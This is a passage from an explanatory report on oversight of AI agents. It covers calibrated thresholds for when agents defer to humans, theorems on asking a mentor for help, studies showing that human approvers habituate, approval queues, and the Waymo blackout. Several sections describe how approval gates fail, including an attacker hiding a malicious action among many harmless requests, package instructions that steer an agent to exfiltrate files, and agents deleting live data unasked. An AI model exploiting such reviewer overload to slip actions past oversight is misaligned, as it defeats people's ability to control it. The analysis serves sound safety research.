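Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, instead limit errors among the cases an AI decides by itself. Their models judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is below a threshold, the case passes to a stronger one. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the system gives no judgement. An escalation system would send these cases to a human.

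The thresholds come from 500 cases that people have already judged. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, it uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with humans, and it stops before this bound exceeds the target. If a model disagrees with people in 8 of 100 cases, the 90% upper bound is about 13%, so the model misses a 10% target. With 40 disagreements in 500 cases, the observed rate is still 8%, but the bound is about 9.8%, so the model meets the target.

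Jung and colleagues rely on the fixed order of the tests to show that the chosen threshold is probably safe. The method can choose a threshold that is too loose only if it wrongly passes the first threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. The upper bound limits the chance of that mistake to 10%, however many thresholds there are.

| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with humans | 85% | 90% |
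| Cases the models decided | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| Runs that met the target | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Runs that met it with GPT-4 and no upper bound | 54.4% | 47.5% |

Each percentage of runs comes from 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases. A threshold based on the observed error rate alone failed about half the time, because the rate in a sample is as likely to be too low as too high. The upper bound fixed this and reduced coverage only slightly. Without it, GPT-4 decided 60.9% of chatbot cases and 57.7% of summaries.

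People also agreed with each other less on the cases the models left undecided. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority's answer in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the others. A single human reviewer could decide the undecided cases, but might not choose the answer most people would.

### The minimum price in questions

A simple calculation gives the smallest number of questions that can meet an error target. Suppose an agent would be wrong in a fraction *μ* of cases, and the target for the cases it decides alone is *α*. At best, it asks only about cases it would get wrong. If it asks about a fraction *s*, the error rate among the rest is (*μ* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). For this to be at most *α*,

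*s* ≥ (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*).

Kotte (2026) proves in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that any method that makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed must abstain at least this often. In the chatbot test, GPT-4 disagreed with humans in 22.2% of cases, so to meet a 15% target it must leave at least 8.5% undecided. Jung and colleagues' system left 36.8% undecided. Such an excess arises partly because confidence scores don't rank the cases perfectly.

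A better score can greatly reduce how often an agent has to ask. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) compared two scores under a 20% limit on risk, and both kept the risk within that limit. The system had to refuse more than 80% of programming tasks with a score based on the probability the model assigned to its own text, but only 30% with the paper's own method.

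The guarantee is also only as good as the labels used for calibration. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes this point about software that turns questions into database queries, where the reported risk depends on those labels. If staff who label the database agent's past cases don't know about finance's disputes, they will mark some bad deletions as correct, and the method will guarantee agreement with their labels, including the wrong ones.

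### What the guarantee means for a single action

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method, conformal risk control, to agents that operate a phone. A separate model, the Guardian, scores the risk of each proposed tap or text entry. If the score is below a threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise, another model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop the task.

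The threshold is the highest one for which

(number of harmful actions let through in calibration + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *α* the risk budget. The added 1 treats the new case as if it might be harmful. With a 1% budget and 99 calibration cases, the threshold must let through no harmful action at all. With fewer than 99, even a perfect record is not enough. For an irreversible deletion with an acceptable error rate of one in 50,000, the company would need at least 49,999 labelled cases.

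Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as a guarantee that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Their formula gives a weaker guarantee because it counts harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the phone carries out only 100, a 1% budget allows ten of those 100 to be harmful, a harm rate of 10% among the actions carried out.

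On 150 tasks designed to test harmful behaviour, the base agent, AutoGLM, had a harm rate of 3.58% alone and 4.37% with CORA. But CORA was better at choosing when to intervene. It raised a measure of correct intervention from 44.4% to 79.8%, and on harmless tasks it intervened unnecessarily only 0.42% of the time. People wrote these test tasks separately from the calibration data, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

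An average error rate can also hide a group of cases with far more errors. If 90% of records are routine and never cause an error, the agent can be wrong about 10% of finance's records and still meet a 1% target overall. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which combines several models and sends uncertain cases to a human, acknowledges that its method does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups. Calibrating separately on finance's records would help, but it would require enough labelled examples.

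### From one decision to a whole task

If an agent has an independent 1% chance of acting wrongly without asking at each decision, the chance of at least one such error in 100 decisions is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

If the errors aren't independent, the chance that a task contains at least one could be as low as 1%, when every error falls in the same few tasks, or as high as 100%, when every task contains exactly one. A guaranteed 1% error rate for each decision is consistent with either figure and anything in between. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's own actions change the cases it meets later, so calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole task.

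A designer can divide the allowed chance of error among the decisions. In a task with 100 decisions, the designer can keep the chance of any error below 1% by allowing each decision a 0.01% chance. This works even if errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. Under the formula in *CORA*, a 0.01% limit requires at least 9,999 calibration cases.

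A stricter target also requires more questions. An agent that is wrong in 1% of decisions when working alone can meet a 1% target per decision without asking anything. To meet a 0.01% target, it must ask for help on at least 0.99% of decisions, or about once per task, even if its doubt score identifies its errors perfectly. With a realistic score, it will have to ask much more often.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks, so only the tasks have to be exchangeable, not the steps within them. A 1% limit per task requires at least 99 completed tasks with the right action labelled at every step. If each task has 100 decisions, that is 9,900 labels, so this method saves little labelling. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 short tasks.

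Whole-task calibration also leads to more questions at each step, because the least certain step determines the task's score. Suppose the agent gives the right option a confidence below 0.30 in 1% of decisions and below 0.02 in 0.01%. A cut-off of 0.30 is enough for a single decision, but a task of 100 decisions may need a cut-off of about 0.02. The agent then asks whenever a second option reaches that confidence.

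Reducing the number of risky decisions avoids this problem. If 95 of the 100 decisions are reversible and the gate applies the guarantee to the other five, a 1% error rate per decision leaves a 4.9% chance of at least one irreversible error. The agent may still make mistakes in the 95 reversible decisions, but someone can correct them.

Testing an agent that works indefinitely is also difficult because a test designed for one fixed sample becomes unreliable if someone repeats it every day and stops when the result looks good. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) avoids this by keeping a running tally for each possible threshold. The tally resembles the winnings of a gambler who bets that the error rate is below the target. If the rate is above the target, the tally has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, however often anyone checks it.

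The system withholds every answer until it has enough evidence to certify a threshold, so at first it makes no decisions alone. It also needs a verifier to check the answer in every round, including rounds when it abstains. This is practical for code with automatic tests, but not if a human has to check every action. The method controls only the rate of errors, so a certified rate of 1% can still leave a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 decisions.

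### Learning with no mistakes allowed

The statistical methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops this assumption and lets an opponent choose every case. For each case, the learner must either give an answer within *ε* of the truth or say "I don't know" and learn the answer. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it must never give a wrong answer, and it must say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. This guarantee covers the whole run, so it doesn't weaken as the number of decisions grows.

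This can be proved if the agent has a list of possible rules and knows that one of them is correct. Suppose the company's retention policy is one of five candidates. The agent acts alone when all the remaining candidates give the same answer, and asks when they differ. Each reply rules out at least one candidate, so the agent asks at most four questions, however many records it handles. In general, with |*H*| possible rules, it asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions.

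Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised each outcome might need to see all of them. But only 90 pairs could be the troublemaker and peacemaker, so an owner who rules out pairs that don't fit the outcomes says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

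The proof requires the true rule to be on the list. If the company's real policy is a sixth one, the five candidates may all give the same wrong answer, and the agent will act on it without asking. The guarantee against wrong answers then fails, although the limit on questions still holds.

Noisy replies also increase the number of questions a learner must ask. If a single reply revealed the exact probability that a coin lands heads, the learner would need one question. When each reply is the result of one toss, Li and colleagues' bound for estimating that probability to within *ε* with confidence 1 − *δ* is (1/(2*ε*²)) ln(2/*δ*) tosses. For 99% confidence, that is about 1,060 tosses to get within 5 percentage points and about 26,500 to get within 1 point. A mentor whose answers vary from day to day similarly increases the number of questions needed.

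For some kinds of rule, the ban on mistakes greatly increases the number of questions a learner must ask. Take a rule that requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once, chosen from *n* possible conditions. A learner that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but one that may not guess can need a number of questions that grows like 2^(*n*/2). With 40 possible conditions, the first makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can need roughly a million questions.

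Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, let the learner make a few mistakes. Suppose there are 100 possible rules with yes-or-no answers, and the learner finds out when it is wrong. If no mistakes are allowed, it may need 99 questions. If one mistake is allowed, it can follow the majority whenever fewer than ten of the remaining rules disagree, and ask otherwise. Each question then rules out at least ten rules, and a mistake leaves at most nine, so it needs fewer than 20 questions. Allowing a mistake is worthwhile if someone can undo it, but not if it destroys the only copy of a record.

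### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an agent that doesn't know which outcomes are bad. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of how the world works and updates those probabilities as it learns. It then collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds *β*, for example 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest reward that any model in this set predicts, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

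At each step, Cohen and Hutter's agent lets a mentor choose the action if the mentor could do sufficiently better according to a randomly sampled model, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For such an event *E*, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

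(1 − *β*)/(*c* *w*).

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. *c* measures how *w* compares with the probability of a second model that is identical to the true one until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

Until *E* happens, no observation can distinguish these two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at *c*. If *β* is close enough to 1, the second model remains in the agent's set. Any plan that causes *E* then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. The proof must also rule out misleading evidence that makes the true model look very unlikely. It uses a bound on gamblers' winnings similar to the one in *Conformal Selective Acting*.

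The designer doesn't have to list the catastrophes or even be able to recognise them, but this protection requires extreme pessimism. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, limiting the probability to 1% requires a *β* of 99.99999%. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a period can help by raising the probability of the true model. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad novelties, so an agent this cautious would avoid a useful new method until the mentor had tried it.

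The proof requires that one of the agent's models match the true world, and that the test for whether *E* has happened be simple enough for those models to include. Cohen and Hutter can allow a very large class of models, but the calculations then become intractable. They also give no limit on how many questions the agent asks before it becomes self-sufficient. They therefore prove that cautious behaviour is possible in principle, but nobody could run this agent on a real database.

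### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask whether an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes while needing less and less help from a mentor. They measure its performance by regret, defined as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want both regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of decisions *T* grows.

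The paper's first theorem shows that an agent cannot, in general, be guaranteed to stay safe if the share of decisions it asks about shrinks toward zero. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe where the mentor would have been safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a slight risk, and asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but together they leave the agent with about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

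The positive result adds two assumptions. First, the mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, at least when mistakes are harmless. Second, the situations must permit local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action the mentor would choose there. Formally, taking the mentor's action for situation *x*′ in situation *x*, instead of the mentor's action for *x*, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

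The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions, and it always asks when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the predicted action. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, the distance rule limits the risk of each, and the product of these two quantities approaches zero. The number of questions is limited because only so many situations in a limited space can be far apart.

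*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. Without a mentor, this can be impossible. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the agent can't find out which is which without risking permanent failure.

The proof divides the agent's lost reward into two parts: the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would, and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations it reaches. Even a permanent error can spoil at most *T* steps. If *R* bounds the total risk the agent adds to the mentor's, the lost reward is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. Since *R* approaches zero, the average loss per step does too.

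How fast this happens depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the bound on the share of decisions that need a question is *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). The bound on *R* has the same form, so the table gives both for a million decisions.

| Dimensions | Bound on the share of decisions with a question, and on added risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
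| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the agent could therefore ask about half its decisions and the theorem still wouldn't rule out a large added risk. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might do much better, but that isn't guaranteed. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a collection of the mentor's past decisions, so the agent wouldn't have to learn everything by asking.

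### When new cases differ from old ones

A change in the mix of a company's records can violate exchangeability even if the agent's error rate on each kind of record stays the same. Suppose the agent errs on 10% of the finance department's records and on no others. If finance records make up 5% of the calibration cases, the overall error rate is 0.5%. If a merger then raises their share to half of all records, the overall error rate rises to 5%.

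If the designer knows what has changed, the calibration can give more weight to the cases that have become more common. Feng and colleagues describe this for phone apps, with weights based on how often each app appears in calibration and in use. This weighting can't help with an app that appears in no calibration case.

Some guarantees still hold after moderate changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on texts from one group of models and tested them on texts from others, and the judges still met their target in more than 90% of runs. This is encouraging for a company that replaces its agent's model, but both groups of texts came from the same chatbot platform. Kotte recommends checking again after any shift. Until then, a company could require approval for the affected actions.

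### When the mentor is wrong or absent

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the human always picks the right option when it is on the list. Suppose the human is wrong 10% of the time, and the robot asks for help on about 67% of its tasks, as it did in the kitchen. The guaranteed success rate then falls from 85% to about 78%, because the human's mistakes can cause up to another 6.7% of tasks to fail. Asking more often then doesn't always help, because each question gives the human another chance to choose wrongly.

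How much safety a regret bound guarantees also depends on the mentor. An agent that perfectly copies a mentor who is likely to cause a catastrophe has zero regret but is just as likely to cause one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to abandon the application.

None of these mentor theorems covers the case where a question goes unanswered. If the deadline passes and the default takes effect, the designer needs a separate argument that the default is safe.

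### When similar situations need different actions

Software often violates the most obvious form of local generalization. A command that deletes a test copy of a database may differ by one word from a command that deletes the live one, and two customer records may be identical except for the owner field. An agent that measures similarity by text will treat the dangerous case as familiar and act without asking.

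Plaut and colleagues reply that the assumption concerns a suitable description of the situation, not its surface appearance. In a description that gives enough weight to ownership, the two records are far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description explicitly, but it must tell how far each new situation is from earlier ones. They compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem.

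This requirement comes close to assuming what the proof was meant to establish, because an agent that always recognised unfamiliar situations would already know most of what it needs to decide when to ask. The theorem is still useful because it shows that recognising these situations is enough when combined with a good mentor and a learnable policy. If someone can name a difference in advance, such as a change in who owns a record, a fixed check in the gate can detect it without measuring similarity.

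## How well do people decide when agents hand decisions to them?

Most proofs about agents asking for help assume that the human answers correctly. When 1,053 people each saw one dangerous command among an agent's ordinary requests, about six in seven approved it. People have done better in other tests, but they tend to get worse when requests are frequent and most are harmless. When requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, some get no answer in time.

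### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic compared human approval with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

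The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table is calculated from these totals and Anthropic's count of cases where only one of the two blocked the command.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Under the cost rule, with the earlier costs of $20 per review and $10,000 per mistake, a reviewer who catches 17% of mistakes is worth asking when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1.2%. For a reviewer who catches 5%, the threshold is 4%.

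Anthropic was testing its own product just before making it the default, under conditions set by the study it commissioned. The sample is large enough that chance matters little, with a plausible range for the human rate of roughly 12% to 16%. The testers may not have behaved like people guarding their own work, because they had no project to lose and may not have known what was normal in an unfamiliar environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

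Because each tester saw only one planted command, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The experiment also doesn't report how often harmless commands were blocked, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands.

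### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts burdensome. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

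Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different things. It also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged minor problems more often in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if both modes were equally safe.

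### Independent studies of reviewers

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approvals get little attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and others may have done so without noticing.

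Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily review the agents' actions with the same care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

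Developers who knew of problems with agents weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

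Records of actual reviews show a similar trend. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most other reviews left comments without a verdict. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months.

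Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also cut their comments most. But better code from the agents could produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. The study had no measure of code quality that could distinguish between the two explanations.

People without a software background did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these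 approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user may welcome a harmless extra action.

Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions warranted questioning, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

### Earlier research on supervising machines

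Psychologists have long studied how well people detect rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock-like dial for rare irregular jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in 100 did. A test with many bad actions may therefore overstate how well people would review a real agent if its bad actions are rare.

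Automation complacency, a related problem, means that people check a machine less because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did simulated flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. They noticed nearly all the failures when monitoring the engines was their only task. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

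One remedy is to make problems less rare. Airport security systems have long inserted false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output in the same way, and rotating reviewers between tasks. A company that did this would know its own reviewers' catch rate and could use it in the cost rule, instead of using the 13.6% from someone else's experiment. The planted requests must not run even if a reviewer approves them.

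Research on self-driving cars has focused on a different problem, the time a person needs to understand the situation when taking over. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted faster than those with seven but made worse decisions. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In a 2017 study of non-emergency handovers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured take-over times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest would have exceeded the ten-second minimum that UN Regulation 157 gives drivers to take over.

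A 2019 analysis of 129 such studies found that drivers took over more slowly if they had been holding a device or looking at something else, and faster if they had already experienced a take-over. Reviewers of AI agents usually have other work too. Someone asked about step 400 of a task may answer in five seconds without working out what the first 399 steps did, so a fast response doesn't show that a review process works well.

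### Fewer and larger questions

If people have limited attention, it seems sensible to ask them a few important questions instead of many small ones. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for this. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently think about the plans. But the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they notice. Many users may have rejected a plan simply because they wanted a different approach, and a plan to "remove inactive customers" might not mention the command that deletes finance's records.

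The timing of questions matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. In one condition they checked the work only at the end, and in the other they also checked it at intermediate points that a mathematical model had chosen to save time. The intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The benefit comes from catching an error before later steps build on it. The experiment measured time and preference, and it didn't compare the chosen points with approval of every step, so it can't show whether fewer questions would prevent more harm.

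A larger question can also be harder to answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a summary that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

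Yan's experiment tested the largest kind of question, a standing rule that settles many decisions at once. Before the day began, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant.

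| | Approve every action | AI screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Actions beyond the request blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed slightly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always use the attention they save to examine the remaining questions more closely.

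The information shown in a question may matter more than the question's size. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine whatever the script contains. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after a change were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. In a good request, the database agent would tell the human that it is about to delete 300 records belonging to finance, that some have open disputes, and that no backup exists.

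### An AI reviewer between the agent and the person

An AI reviewer can save human attention either by deciding most cases itself, as auto mode does, or by approving harmless actions and forwarding the rest to a person. In Yan's experiment, forwarding let through more of the actions the user needed than automatic blocking would have, but also more excessive ones. The screening model forwarded all seven excessive actions, and participants approved 46% of them. It also forwarded three of the 11 actions the user needed. Blocking everything it forwarded would have stopped all seven excessive actions but allowed only eight of the 11 needed ones (73%). With participants deciding the forwarded cases, 97% of the needed actions went ahead.

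Anthropic's figures suggest that having a human approve every action on top of auto mode would add little. If either could block a command, together they would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. As with the pairs of checkers that share errors, the testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, catching only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it caught.

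Replacing human approval with a classifier still has drawbacks. A classifier gives much the same answer each time it sees the same command, so one blind spot can affect every user, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running its tests. The tool that fetches the files steals data, but the command looks like ordinary preparation, and Willison can't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. A human approving commands one at a time might well miss it too.

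People also know things that nobody has written down. A finance officer may remember yesterday's phone call about a disputed account, while an AI reviewer has no record of the call.

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating the routine part of a job also takes away the everyday practice that kept people skilled, while leaving them only the hardest cases. A reviewer who receives two questions a month from an agent may be attentive but no longer know how the system works.

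Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is consistent with its experiment. An engineer who is responsible for a live database and gets one question a week is in a very different position from a tester facing the fiftieth prompt of a session. The engineer would probably catch far more than 13.6%, but nobody seems to have measured how much more.

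### When questions arrive faster than answers

Suppose three reviewers each clear 20 requests an hour, or 60 in total. If 50 requests arrive each hour, they keep up on average. But if requests arrive at random and take varying times to decide, standard queueing formulas give a 13% chance that a request waits more than ten minutes before anyone looks at it. With a fourth reviewer, the chance falls to 0.2%. The team of three is busy five-sixths of the time, which leaves too little slack to meet a ten-minute deadline reliably.

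Three reviewers who together clear one request a minute fall behind by 40 an hour when 100 requests arrive each hour. After 15 minutes, ten requests are waiting, and clearing them takes ten minutes. If the reviewers take the oldest first and expired requests stay in the queue, every request that arrives after that misses the deadline. If the software removes expired requests, the reviewers can still answer about 60 of every 100 in time, and the default applies to the other 40.

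Even if requests return to 50 an hour after one hour at 100, the backlog of 40 shrinks by only ten an hour, so new requests keep missing the deadline for about three more hours.

Reviewers can avoid a backlog by spending less time on each request. To clear 100 requests an hour, these three reviewers would have to decide each one in 1.8 minutes instead of 3, and would probably miss more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the load rises. Sending the reviewer more actions improves safety up to a point, then reduces it. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless requests. Because the reviewer is a formula and all the results come from the same 125 actions, the paper illustrates the danger but doesn't show how many requests a real person can handle.

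The average rate of requests is a poor guide to staffing because requests tend to arrive together. If 1,000 agents each send one request every 20 hours, independently, the total will average 50 an hour, usually fall between 36 and 64, and almost never reach 100. But agents that run the same model under the same rule become uncertain about the same things. If an expired password or a failed database makes one agent in ten ask for help, 100 extra requests arrive almost at once. An agent waiting for an answer can also hold up others, causing them to stop and ask for help too.

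When a surge of requests has a single cause, one answer is often enough. The software can group similar requests so that a reviewer settles them together. This works well if the cases are alike, but it spreads a mistake to all of them if they aren't. The software can also prioritize the requests where delay would do the most harm, and stop agents from starting new work until the backlog clears.

### The San Francisco blackout

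On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The worker advises the car but doesn't drive it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

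The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. The cars were designed to wait until someone answered, so some stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

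Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it can't be used to work out how often a dark signal left a car stuck. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

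*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. The hotline, which was meant for getting stalled cars moved, was overloaded at the same time as the remote workers and for the same reason. The city was asking for stricter rules, but its account gives times and places for the main incidents, and Waymo later acknowledged that the surge had slowed its hotline.

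Waymo's account points to a backlog of requests, though some experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting of requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests strictly in order could have meant telling a car to proceed when it had no room to move.

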